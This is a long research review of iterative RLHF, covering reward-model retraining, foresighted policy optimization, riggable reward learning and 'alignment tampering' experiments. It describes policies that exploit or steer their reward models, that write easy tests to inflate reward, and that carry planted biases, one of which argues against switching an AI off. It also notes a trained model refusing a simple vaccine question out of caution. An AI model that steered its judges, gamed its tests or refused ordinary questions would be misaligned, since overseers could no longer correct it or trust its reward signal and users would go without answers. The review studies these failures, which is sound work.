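At the resting point, the reward model's score equals true utility apart from a tiny effect of regularisation, so comparing the two on the policy's current response would reveal no error. The policy and reward model are performatively stable as a pair. The error shows up only when the current response is compared with nearby ones, because the reward model gives a higher score to a response a step further along the line that is actually worse. Labelling a few varied responses around the current one would expose this.

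The second simulation uses a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each response consists of ten numbers, and utility again has a single peak. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps and contributes five new samples, and the reward model trains on the latest 50 samples. On average over five random seeds, the ordinary policy approached the peak and then drifted away.

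Widening both of the reward model's hidden layers to 256 units also largely eliminated the collapse. So did keeping every sample from all 4,000 rounds, which brought the ordinary policy close to the peak. Increasing the buffer from one sample to 500 did not reliably help, but 500 samples cover only the last 100 rounds. Developers who already keep all their preference pairs may therefore avoid much of this problem without changing how they train the policy.

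Retraining without foresight can also work when the new data include outside information. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, against a discriminator that compared its responses with 4,000 human demonstrations on eight features. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the policy exploited response length. Continually refitting it on recent responses suppressed the exploit, and they saw no instability. The human demonstrations gave the discriminator a point of comparison that the policy could not remove.

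### Foresighted policy optimization

Gauthier and colleagues' remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's objective, multiplied by a coefficient γ. The exact term requires inverting H, which has a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. They therefore replace H with the identity matrix, use the reward model's current parameters instead of its best fit, and count only a response's effect on its own score. For squared error, this "relaxed" correction is

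−γ · (r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where ‖∇r(y)‖² measures how strongly the score of y reacts to changes in the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. If γ equals the reward model's learning rate, the corrected reward is approximately the score y would get after one training step on y.

The correction contains U, so it gives the policy direct information about true utility. In the linear simulation, γ is 0.1 and ‖∇r(y)‖² is the squared length of the response, which is 12 at the peak. Near the peak, the policy is therefore maximising −0.2 times the reward model's score plus 1.2 times true utility, minus the penalty on large numbers, and unsurprisingly it finds the peak. The ten-dimensional simulation uses U in the same way. Neither simulation includes a control that adds true utility to the reward without the steering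 formula, so they can't separate the benefit of foresight from the benefit of access to true utility.

A developer doesn't have U, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" version. A training step on y changes y's score by an amount approximately proportional to the correction, so they estimate the correction by subtracting the previous reward model's score for y from the current one's. If the last update lowered the score of this kind of response, lookahead lowers its reward further. In effect, they assume that the next update will continue in the direction of the last one. For preference pairs, they apply the same method to the difference between the two responses' scores.

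The derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. This assumption failed at all 81 points that Gauthier and colleagues checked in the neural-network simulation. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with H⁻¹ (average cosine similarity 0.96), which supports replacing H with the identity matrix. But this agreement doesn't restore the theorem, because without a single minimum there is no unique best response for the policy to anticipate.

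### A test with Llama

The language-model experiment starts from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and runs for 500 iterations with one prompt each. The policy generates eight responses of at most 32 tokens, the algorithm selects one, and the policy trains to imitate it. Ordinary training selects the response with the highest reward-model score, while the FPO versions add their correction to the score before selecting. The reward model then trains on the selected response paired with one from a frozen copy of the starting model.

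A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that often attract false answers.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

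The relaxed version's advantage is far too large to be explained by which questions happened to be chosen. Lookahead's advantage is much less certain. It won 30% of all comparisons, lost 25% and tied 46%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All the training runs used the same random seed, so neither test accounts for variation between runs.

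The relaxed version had the stronger result, but it used the labeller's preferences when selecting responses, whereas ordinary training used them only to train the reward model. Lookahead selected responses without those preferences, yet its estimate of whether the reward model was overconfident had the right sign for 93% of candidates. The relaxed version still beat lookahead easily, so much of its gain may come from the extra label information.

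The labels are far removed from human preferences. They favour whichever response is more predictable under the frozen Llama model, measured by average log-probability per token, and a predictable response can be false or useless. The policy started from this same model, so the relaxed correction favours text that the starting policy was likely to write, much as a KL penalty would. Gauthier and colleagues compare the three trained policies only with one another, so the relaxed version may have improved on the starting model, or it may simply have changed less from it than the other two did.

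Their selected examples suggest that caution may also have contributed to the result. Asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the relaxed version declined to answer, while the ordinarily trained policy correctly said that none do. The relaxed version also failed to identify the United Arab Emirates from an easy description. The grading instructions penalize confident falsehoods, so a cautious model may win comparisons on TruthfulQA even when its caution makes it less helpful.

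Finally, the experiment trained only the last layer of the reward model. This can reweight the features that the network already computes, but it can't add new ones. Collapse was worst in the simulations under a similar condition, so the experiment can't show how often collapse occurs when developers retrain the whole reward model. The pipeline ran in about ten hours, mostly on a laptop, and Gauthier and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

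### Foresight with fallible labels

In the derivation, U is both what people want and what the reward model trains on. Real labels often differ from what people would want on reflection, and when they do, the labels replace U in the algebra. In the example of the reward model with a single score, the effective reward then equals the label, including any mistake in it.

Suppose the reward model gives two answers a score of 2 each. One is accurate and has a true utility of 2. The other flatters the user and has a true utility of 1, but the labeller likes flattery and would rate it 3. When γ · ‖∇r(y)‖² is 0.5, relaxed FPO moves each answer's score halfway to the value used as its true utility.

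| Answer | Current score | Corrected with true utility | Corrected with the labeller's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flattering | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Ordinary training does not yet favour either the accurate answer or the flattering one. Training with foresight favours the accurate answer if the labels are truthful and the flattering answer if they aren't. A policy with foresight would therefore correct the reward model's errors but exploit the labellers' errors. The language model does not need to plan or understand its training for this to happen, because the incentive is built into the reward.

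In this example, foresight only speeds up the process, because ordinary training would learn the same flattery a round later, once the reward model had fitted the labels. The exact steering term also rewards a response for raising the scores of other responses. If raters approve of a confident but wrong answer to a medical question, retraining may raise the scores of confident answers to many other questions, and the term would reward the policy for all of those increases. Gauthier and colleagues note that the term gives a bonus to samples that push the reward model towards overestimating them, but they describe an optimal policy as "naturally self-correcting", which is true only when the labels penalize overestimation.

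The labellers' preferences may change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies systems that can alter the preferences they are supposed to satisfy, and argues that existing alignment methods may reward them for doing so. It compares eight definitions of alignment for this situation and finds that each either fails to rule out undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

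### Short-sightedness as a safeguard

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. They call the learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it learns on average. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking earns a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and medicine earns 1 under the doctor's. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

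A gridworld version shows that the agent may also avoid learning. Both parents would say "doctor", but until the agent asks, its reward is the average of the two reward functions. The policy that maximizes the agent's expected reward skips the question and collects the banker's money. That expected reward is 4.9, but the policy's reward under the correct function is −0.1.

In a training pipeline, the counterpart would be a policy that avoids writing responses whose labels would lower its later scores. In Gauthier and colleagues' model, the policy has little opportunity to do this, because the reward model learns from everything the policy writes. Real pipelines label only a sample of responses, and the risk grows if the policy behaves differently on the prompts developers choose for labelling.

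Armstrong and colleagues prefer uninfluenceable learning processes, in which the agent's actions can reveal the right reward function but not alter it. A process with truthful labels and a reward model able to fit them exactly would come close, because the policy could affect how quickly the reward model learned but not what it eventually learned. The steering term also disappears under these conditions. Where the term is large, the process is riggable, and FPO gives the policy an incentive to rig it.

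They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by having the agent maximise the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. In RLHF, this would mean training the judge on labels for a fixed policy's responses, which brings back the blind spots that retraining is supposed to remove. Fresh samples are useful because the policy determines the judge's training data, which is also how the policy influences the judge.

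Ordinary iterative RLHF retrains the reward model on fresh policy samples but does not train the policy to anticipate that retraining. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explain why this combination can be safe in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their gridworld has two switches that set the reward for collecting rocks and diamonds. The switches wrongly favour rocks at first, but a visit to the user resets them to favour diamonds. An agent that maximises all its future rewards turns both switches on and collects everything. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will last gains nothing by touching the switches or avoiding the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. Ordinary RLHF resembles the second agent, and FPO makes it more like the first.

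*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested short-sighted training on a language model that writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. The tests are like preference data, since the model's early output determines how its later output is graded. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Short-sighted training, which trains each step only on its own immediate reward, gave a lower measured reward but better code.

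Under this method, any foresight comes from an overseer who approves steps that look useful but doesn't observe their consequences. In a related task, when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the result of running a frozen model on the next step, the cheating returned. Lookahead FPO likewise bases its correction on an observed consequence, the reward model's last update. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that short-sighted training doesn't stop a single response from exploiting a blind spot, which is the failure FPO is meant to address.

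Developers can also introduce foresight by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing the data they will face. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so an agent trained only on immediate reward should always defect. Simple policy-gradient learners almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner's reward was still immediate. Learners that happened to cooperate had better scores at selection time, so their parameters spread.

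Suppose a developer trains several policies through several rounds, each with its own reward model, and keeps the one with the highest final score. This similarly selects for policies whose outputs have led their reward models to give inflated scores, even if no training step rewards a policy for steering its reward model. Using an outside reference to choose between the policies would avoid this.

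As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose rotating learners between environments, so that one learner's investment benefits another. The equivalent here would be to score each policy with a reward model retrained on a different policy's outputs. Rotation brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma down to near its usual level in most settings. It did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests shift faster and further.

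## Simulated training with a known correct reward

The mathematical models show when retraining could correct a judge, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers run simulations in which they fix the correct reward in advance. A program or a large reward model supplies both the training labels and the final scores.

### Early comparisons, 2017 to 2022

The earliest of these tests used video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on comparisons between clips one or two seconds long while an agent learned from the model's scores. In some runs, they used the task's true reward to pick the better clip. They normally collected labels throughout training. When they collected the same number at the start instead, the agents did badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid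 losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. An untrained agent rarely scores, so the early clips presumably taught the reward model much more about losing points than winning them.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues made the same comparison with a language model and human labels. They trained one policy against a reward model that they refitted 19 times on newly written summaries, and another against a reward model fitted once to the original model's summaries. Both runs used 60,000 labels. Raters preferred the first policy's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. On a simpler task, continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, refitting the reward model made no difference.

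The 64% is weaker evidence than it looks. Repeating runs with human labels was expensive, and in the same set of comparisons a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 on 60% of Reddit posts, so chance differences between runs can evidently be this large. The final raters also followed the same instructions as the training labellers, who had rewarded copying. On news articles, the refreshed policy copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles.

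Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to debug a system that collected labels and trained at the same time, and hard to catch careless labellers before their labels reached the reward model. They recommended collecting labels in batches, as developers now do when they train in rounds.

Most later simulations copy the gold-reward set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They ran only one round, but they worked out what further rounds should achieve. In their reinforcement learning runs, the rise and fall of the gold reward followed

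R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

Now suppose that developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

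k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k. For a fixed total distance, the second round adds 0.69 times b·d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. Retraining doesn't change the constant a, to which Gao and colleagues attribute losses from random noise in the scores, so it doesn't reduce those losses. They left both assumptions for others to test.

### Four rounds with a gold labeller

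Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, each of which added 1,000 labelled pairs and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and a separate reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the trained reward model and the labelling model. They used eight random seeds for almost every variant, but four for the variant that uses only the latest pairs and reward model and restarts the policy.

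| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Keep all; sample from every round; use only the latest | Keeping all gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward models | Use the latest; average the scores; average the weights; take the lowest score | Little difference with small reward models |
| Policy's starting point | Original checkpoint; blend; latest checkpoint | The original checkpoint was the most reliable |

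When Wolf and colleagues kept all pairs and restarted the policy each time, the gap between the reward model's average score and the gold model's narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same KL divergence. This is good evidence of correction. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every option they tried.

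The flattening doesn't show that the process had converged. Wolf and colleagues point out that the convergence theorem for performative prediction doesn't cover their loop, because a small change in the reward model can make reinforcement learning produce a very different policy.

Keeping all pairs also gives the fourth reward model 4,000 labels, while the first had 1,000. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The threshold may be different for Wolf and colleagues' models, but part of their improvement could come from having more labels. The variants that hold the total at 1,000 also scored much better in the fourth round than in the first and avoided the collapse, so fresh samples help even when the number of labels stays the same. These variants did worse than the one that kept all pairs, especially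 at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A single round with 4,000 pairs from the starting policy would show how much the extra labels help on their own, but Wolf and colleagues report no such run. Christiano and colleagues held the number of labels fixed and also found that fresh samples helped.

Developers could instead preserve old evidence by keeping the old reward models. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or weights did no better than using the latest model alone. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of 160-million-parameter models did nearly as well as keeping all pairs, and so did training the policy on the lowest score from any of the models. But both methods require running up to four reward models on every response during policy training. A developer who still has the old pairs can get the same benefit by training one reward model on all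 the pairs.

### Why continued policies did not recover

The policies that continued from the latest checkpoint over-optimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original checkpoint improved every round under the same rule for sampling old pairs, so the difference in results came from the starting checkpoint.

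Wolf and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. After long training, the policy writes much the same response every time, so it rarely produces the alternatives that a better reward model would score highly. Its response pairs probably also differ too little to improve the reward model much. Blending the latest checkpoint with its starting point worked better, and the average gold score rose steadily, but this didn't recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

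This result doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that the policy continues from one round to the next but also relies on rounds short enough for the labeller to step in before the policy has moved far. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps regardless of the gold score, with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, and many policies had passed their peak long before the next labels arrived. Their result shows that retraining the reward model may come too late to save the policy, but not that continuing is always a mistake, and they stress early stopping for pipelines that continue. Restarting is the safer default because real developers have no gold score they can use to decide when to stop.

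### Comparing distributions of scores

A reward model with a small average error can still lead policy training to favour responses it scores too highly. Suppose it scores 99 responses correctly and gives the hundredth five points too many. Its average error is only 0.05 points, but policy training will favour the hundredth response if it now has the highest score. Wolf and colleagues therefore compare the full distributions of scores as well as the averages.

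They first rescale each model's scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy. This uses a similarity measure that is 1 for two identical scores and approaches 0 as they move apart:

discrepancy² = average similarity among gold scores + average similarity among reward-model scores − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

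The result is zero if the two distributions are the same. When Wolf and colleagues kept all pairs and restarted the policy, the discrepancy fell at first in each of the four rounds, as the policy began to produce the kinds of responses that the reward model had trained on. It then rose again as the policy moved beyond them, and this rise was fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore widened the range of responses on which the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still move outside that range.

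The measure has its own weakness because it ignores which response received which score. If the gold model scores three responses 1, 0 and −1 and the reward model scores them −1, 0 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the reward model ranks every pair in the wrong order. Conversely, stretching out the highest scores changes the distribution without changing any ranking. Counting how often the two models rank a pair the same way would have tested correction more directly.

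### Refitting the judge without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old pairs with a statistical method called importance weighting. They multiply each pair's loss by

(current policy's probability of A × its probability of B) / (starting policy's probability of A × its probability of B).

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write each of the two responses in a pair, that pair counts four times as much. With enough pairs, the weighted average loss is close to the average loss on the current policy's responses, so minimising it fits the reward model to those responses.

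Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label about 278,000 pairs from the starting policy. After every 100,000 training samples, they refitted the reward model, moved the anchor of the KL penalty to the latest policy, and continued training from there. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time with a fixed reward model, 71.4% after one refit and 73.6% after two, averaged over three seeds. With 6.9 billion parameters and a single seed, two refits raised the win rate from 64.9% to 79.8%. On a chatbot task, gains were only about three points. In a longer run, the win rate levelled off, at 74.4% after three refits and 74.9% after four.

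However, a more accurate reward model may explain little of these gains. Probability ratios for whole summaries vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues cap each ratio at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001. This can increase a pair's weight by at most 0.23%, and a pair that has become less likely by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ keeps about 90% of its weight. Powers of up to 0.03, which flatten the ratios less, didn't improve the results.

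Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. With the original reward model and no other changes, the policy won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving only the anchor of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further from its starting point. The reweighting may have added something, but each figure comes from a single seed, and win rates in the main experiment varied by two or three points between seeds. Lowering the KL coefficient alone also helped, but less than the full method did.

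These experiments also complicate the advice to restart, because the policy continued from its latest checkpoint and kept improving. Its reward model had far more labels than Wolf and colleagues' models did. Its KL coefficient was 0.05, which is not strictly comparable with theirs because the reward scales may differ.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested fresh samples without an outside labeller, using their own version of a method that Hao Lang and colleagues proposed in 2024. The policy writes ten replies to each prompt, and another language model groups replies that imply one another. If the largest group has at least four replies, the method labels a reply from that group as better than a reply from another group. Retraining on these labels gave a lower win rate than leaving the reward model fixed in three of four comparisons. On Reddit summaries with the 1-billion-parameter policy,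 the win rate was 57.1% with retraining and 62.9% with the fixed reward model, though results varied widely between seeds. The method favours whatever the policy already writes most often, so fresh samples alone don't guarantee an improvement.

### Larger models in 2026

Wolf and colleagues' models are tiny by current standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

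√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Either too few labels or too little movement can therefore limit the gain. To use their labels fully, developers should let K grow in proportion to log M.

Under this law, extra labels help slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises √log M by only about 10%. If the law holds for data sets this small, the growing number of labels probably explains little of the improvement that Wolf and colleagues saw.

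Aouad and colleagues' experiment is a larger version of Gao and colleagues' study. It covers a single round, so it doesn't test retraining. Aouad and colleagues' theory also assumes that researchers choose the pairs without information about the rewards. A policy trained on earlier labels violates this assumption, because those labels influence which responses it writes.

*Alignment Tampering* repeats the multi-round recipe, with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and a bias already present in the preference data. The policy's bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and its growth slowed only from the fourth. If other errors are this persistent, experiments with two or three rounds could miss a correction that comes later.

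### A labeller who is never wrong

In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the gold model's labels are correct by definition. It can label every pair, and its standard stays the same in every round. Human labellers are much less reliable. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers on which of four summaries to choose only 46% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

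Consistent errors in the labels are a more serious problem than random disagreement, because a gold-reward simulation can't detect them. Aouad and colleagues prove that their law keeps the same form when labels are noisy, provided the noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula. But if the gold model consistently overrates long answers, a reward model that learns to do the same moves closer to the gold model, which counts as correction in the experiment. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their design, which measures the gap between the reward model and the labels but not between the labels and what people want.

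Wolf and colleagues' results therefore describe retraining under favourable conditions, and even then four rounds didn't eliminate over-optimisation. Ackermann and colleagues also tried a more realistic labeller, replacing their gold model with GPT-4.1 nano. The win rate was 57.0% with a fixed reward model and 70.4% after two refits. But GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training data and judged the final results, so a policy that had learned to exploit the labeller's biases would also have won more often.

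## Experiments with a planted bias that comes with better answers

A labeller who always picks the better answer can still mislead the judge if the better answers share an irrelevant feature. In *Alignment Tampering*, Dongyoon Hahm, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Kimin Lee built a policy whose good answers keep mentioning AI, whatever the question, while its bad answers don't. They call it alignment tampering when a policy's outputs skew the preference data in this way and training then strengthens the unwanted feature, whether or not the policy detects that it is being trained.

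### How an irrelevant word gains credit

In the simplest version, Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to imitate two sets of responses. One set is accurate and safe but uses the word "AI" in almost every sentence. The other omits the word and tells the user to do something harmful. The resulting policy writes each kind about half the time.

Suppose someone asks this policy how to store leftover soup. One answer says to chill it within two hours and adds that AI can help plan meals. The other says to leave it on the counter for a week. A sensible labeller would pick the first answer, but the label doesn't include the reason, so the reward model learns to reward both the sound advice and the word "AI".

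Hahm and colleagues tested this version with best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N answers and the reward model picks one. They did not train the policy further. The word appeared in 45.4% of single answers, 81.6% of answers picked from four and 97.2% of answers picked from sixteen.

The main experiments use a policy that mentions AI mainly when the prompt contains a phrase found in about a fifth of prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a preference pair. In 41.2% of pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. Reinforcement learning against the resulting reward model raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 0.19 to 1.00, so the habit spread to prompts without the phrase. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy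 on the pairs without a separate reward model, had the same effect. In both cases, GPT-4.1 also increasingly preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's.

When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its labels preferred the one with "AI" in 76.9% of similar comparisons. This reversal is the paper's clearest evidence that a reward model can learn an error from sensible labels.

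People made much the same choices as GPT-4.1. Twenty crowdworkers picked the best and worst of four answers to each of 1,000 prompts. In 36.1% of cases, the best answer contained the word and the worst didn't, while the reverse was true in 1.3%. The survey didn't include pairs matched for quality, so it can't show what the crowdworkers thought of the word itself.

Hahm and colleagues planted nine other biases, including promotion of Nike, claims that women are superior to men, and arguments against switching the AI off. Best-of-N sampling made all nine more common.

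### The size of the quality gap

Hahm and colleagues also varied how much better the biased answers were. Answers with the word were only slightly better than answers without it in a weak-correlation condition, and about equally good in a no-correlation condition.

| Condition | Only the chosen answer has the word | Only the rejected answer has it | Share of these pairs won by the answer with the word |
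|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 41.21% | 0.12% | 99.7% |
| Weak correlation | 22.56% | 0.66% | 97.2% |
| No correlation | 5.74% | 9.21% | 38.4% |

With no correlation, the bias didn't grow. With a weak correlation, it rose from 11.0% of single answers to 33.2% of best-of-sixteen answers. A preference label doesn't record how much better an answer is, so an answer that is always slightly better earns the same labels as one that is always far better. The last column shows that in the weak condition the quality gap was small, but the word still predicted the label almost perfectly.

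A reward model can amplify the bias even when the feature is uncommon in its training data. Hahm and colleagues added pairs in which only the chosen answer had the word to an ordinary preference dataset. When these pairs made up 5% of the total, the reward model amplified the bias about as much as one trained on the original tampered data.

### Separating the judge's error from the policy's habits

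A better reward model would not have solved the problem. Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models unconnected to the tampered data. In pairs with otherwise similar content, these models scored the answer without "AI" higher about 70% to 87% of the time. Yet when the researchers used them to select from the policy's own answers, the word became more common in the selected answers as the number of candidates grew. The policy's answers without the word were so bad that Skywork-Reward, one of the four models, gave them an average score of −37, compared with −6 for answers with it.

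This fits *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which found that whether training increases or reduces a behaviour depends on the covariance between the behaviour and reward among the starting policy's responses. A behaviour can therefore increase even if the judge doesn't reward it directly.

The tampered reward model scored the policy's own answers 8.5 points higher on average when they contained the word "AI". When the content was otherwise similar, the difference was only 0.6 points, so most of the 8.5-point gap probably reflects the quality of the answers rather than the word itself.

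Even 0.6 points could matter in long training runs. The KL coefficient in the main experiment was 0.001, so the penalty for adding a word to an otherwise good answer was tiny. To isolate the reward model's effect, Hahm and colleagues took two clean models, whose good answers were no more likely to mention AI than their other answers, and trained them against reward models trained on the tampered data. At the checkpoints with the highest win rates, Qwen3-4B used the word in 21.4% of its answers, up from 10.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B in 15.0%, up from 11.0%. The biased reward model was enough to increase use of the word, but by much less than in the main experiment, where the policy had few good answers without it.

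Changing how the reward model learned from the tampered pairs helped against the bias only when it also limited the policy's improvement. Averaging the weights of several reward models gave a model that favored the word in 96.8% of matched comparisons, presumably because all of them had learned the same error. InfoRM, which limits how much information about a response the reward model retains, and RRM, which adds pairs in which the losing answer was written for a different prompt, both slowed the bias. Under reinforcement learning, the bias peaked at 59% with InfoRM and 67% with RRM, but win rates against the original policy reached only 64% and 70%, compared with over 90% for averaged weights.

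### Five rounds of retraining

Hahm and colleagues then tested whether new labels would correct the judge. In each new round, they added 2,560 pairs from the best policy so far, again ranked by GPT-4.1, and restarted the policy from its original checkpoint.

| Round | Total pairs | Only the chosen answer has the word | Both answers have it | What happened to the bias in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
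| 1 | 5,120 | 41.21% | 3.12% | Rose quickly to nearly 100% |
| 2 | 7,680 | 28.52% | 34.38% | Rose about as quickly |
| 3 | 10,240 | 22.48% | 49.69% | Rose about as quickly |
| 4 | 12,800 | 18.32% | 59.41% | Rose more slowly |
| 5 | 15,360 | 16.88% | 64.52% | Growth largely suppressed |

Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Hahm and colleagues attribute the change in the bias to the new pairs. By the end of the first round, the policy used the word in almost every answer, so both answers in a new pair usually contained it. When both answers contain the word, its presence can't be the reason one is labelled better. As these pairs accumulated, the data became less biased overall.

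The percentages make this dilution look more like correction than it was. Multiplying them by the number of pairs shows that about 97% of the pairs added for the second round had the word in both answers. The number of pairs in which only the chosen answer had the word never fell, and it grew from about 2,110 in the first round to about 2,590 in the fifth. The number in which an answer without the word beat one with it was about six in both the first and fifth rounds, so over five rounds the policy produced almost no direct evidence that the word was unnecessary.

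Pairs in which both answers contain the word can still reduce its credit indirectly. Suppose a judge gives one point for a unit of quality and one point for the word. In the original pairs, the better answer is one unit better and is the only one with the word. Labellers choose it 88% of the time, which matches the judge's prediction for a two-point lead. Now add pairs in which both answers have the word and one is a unit better. Labellers again choose the better answer 88% of the time, but the judge predicts only 73% from a one-point lead. To fit both sets of labels, it must give two points for a unit of quality and none for the word.

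This mechanism would be a real correction, but it doesn't explain the fifth round well. A judge that rewarded only quality should have behaved like the outside reward models. It should have raised quality and bias together, because the policy was back at its original checkpoint, where good answers contain the word. Instead, both rose slowly.

One possible explanation is that later reward models learned to penalise the word "AI". GPT-4.1 prefers answers without it, other things being equal, and may also have favoured the answer with fewer mentions when both used it. Reward models trained on those preferences would have given lower scores to most of the original policy's good answers, because those answers use the word. Testing each round's reward model on matched pairs would check this, but Hahm and colleagues report no such test for the later rounds.

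The share of one-sided pairs can't be the whole explanation either, and the rest of the data evidently matters. In the mixing experiment, a 5% share was enough to amplify the bias, while in the fifth round the share was still 16.9%.

### Continuing from the latest checkpoint

This test's design favours recovery, because restarting the policy discards the habit. Hahm and colleagues didn't test a policy that continues from its latest checkpoint, but their results suggest what would happen.

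Such a policy would begin the second round with the word in nearly every answer. A judge that was indifferent to the word would not train the policy to drop it, and a KL penalty measured from the latest checkpoint would discourage any change. Few new pairs would compare an answer that had the word with one that lacked it. If one answer in a thousand lacked the word, four answers to each of 2,560 prompts would include about ten without it, and some of those would lose because they were bad answers. The loss of variety that Wolf and colleagues saw in continued policies would make such pairs even rarer.

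Recovery would then depend on labellers who disliked the word and on answers that used it to different degrees, so that a preference for fewer mentions could gradually reduce its use. If labellers didn't notice or mind a bias, nothing in the loop would correct the policy. The retrained reward model might predict new labels very well while the policy kept the bias.

### Detecting the bias from clusters of answers

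A policy with this flaw writes two distinct kinds of answer, which developers can look for. Hahm and colleagues sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and recorded the language model's internal representation of each answer. For each prompt, they used half the answers to find the direction that best separated high-scoring from low-scoring ones, then tested whether the other half formed more than one cluster along that direction.

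The test flagged 50 prompts for the tampered policy and two for an ordinary model. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the one that triggered the habit. But 56% of the flagged prompts didn't contain that phrase, and the test missed 44% of the prompts that did. The test wrongly flagged some prompts even though none of their 512 answers contained the word, probably because the reward model was separating good answers from bad ones.

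Developers can therefore use clusters to decide where to look, but not to tell whether the difference between the groups is a fault. They would also need to run the test on the policy before training, because the groups it relies on may merge once training has put the word in every answer.

### Evidence from ordinary models

One objection is that Hahm and colleagues engineered the correlation. Their policy had learned to give good advice with the word and dangerous advice without it, and no developer would start from such a model. They acknowledge that whether the problem "emerges naturally in standard LLM training remains an open question". Their experiments show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often it operates.

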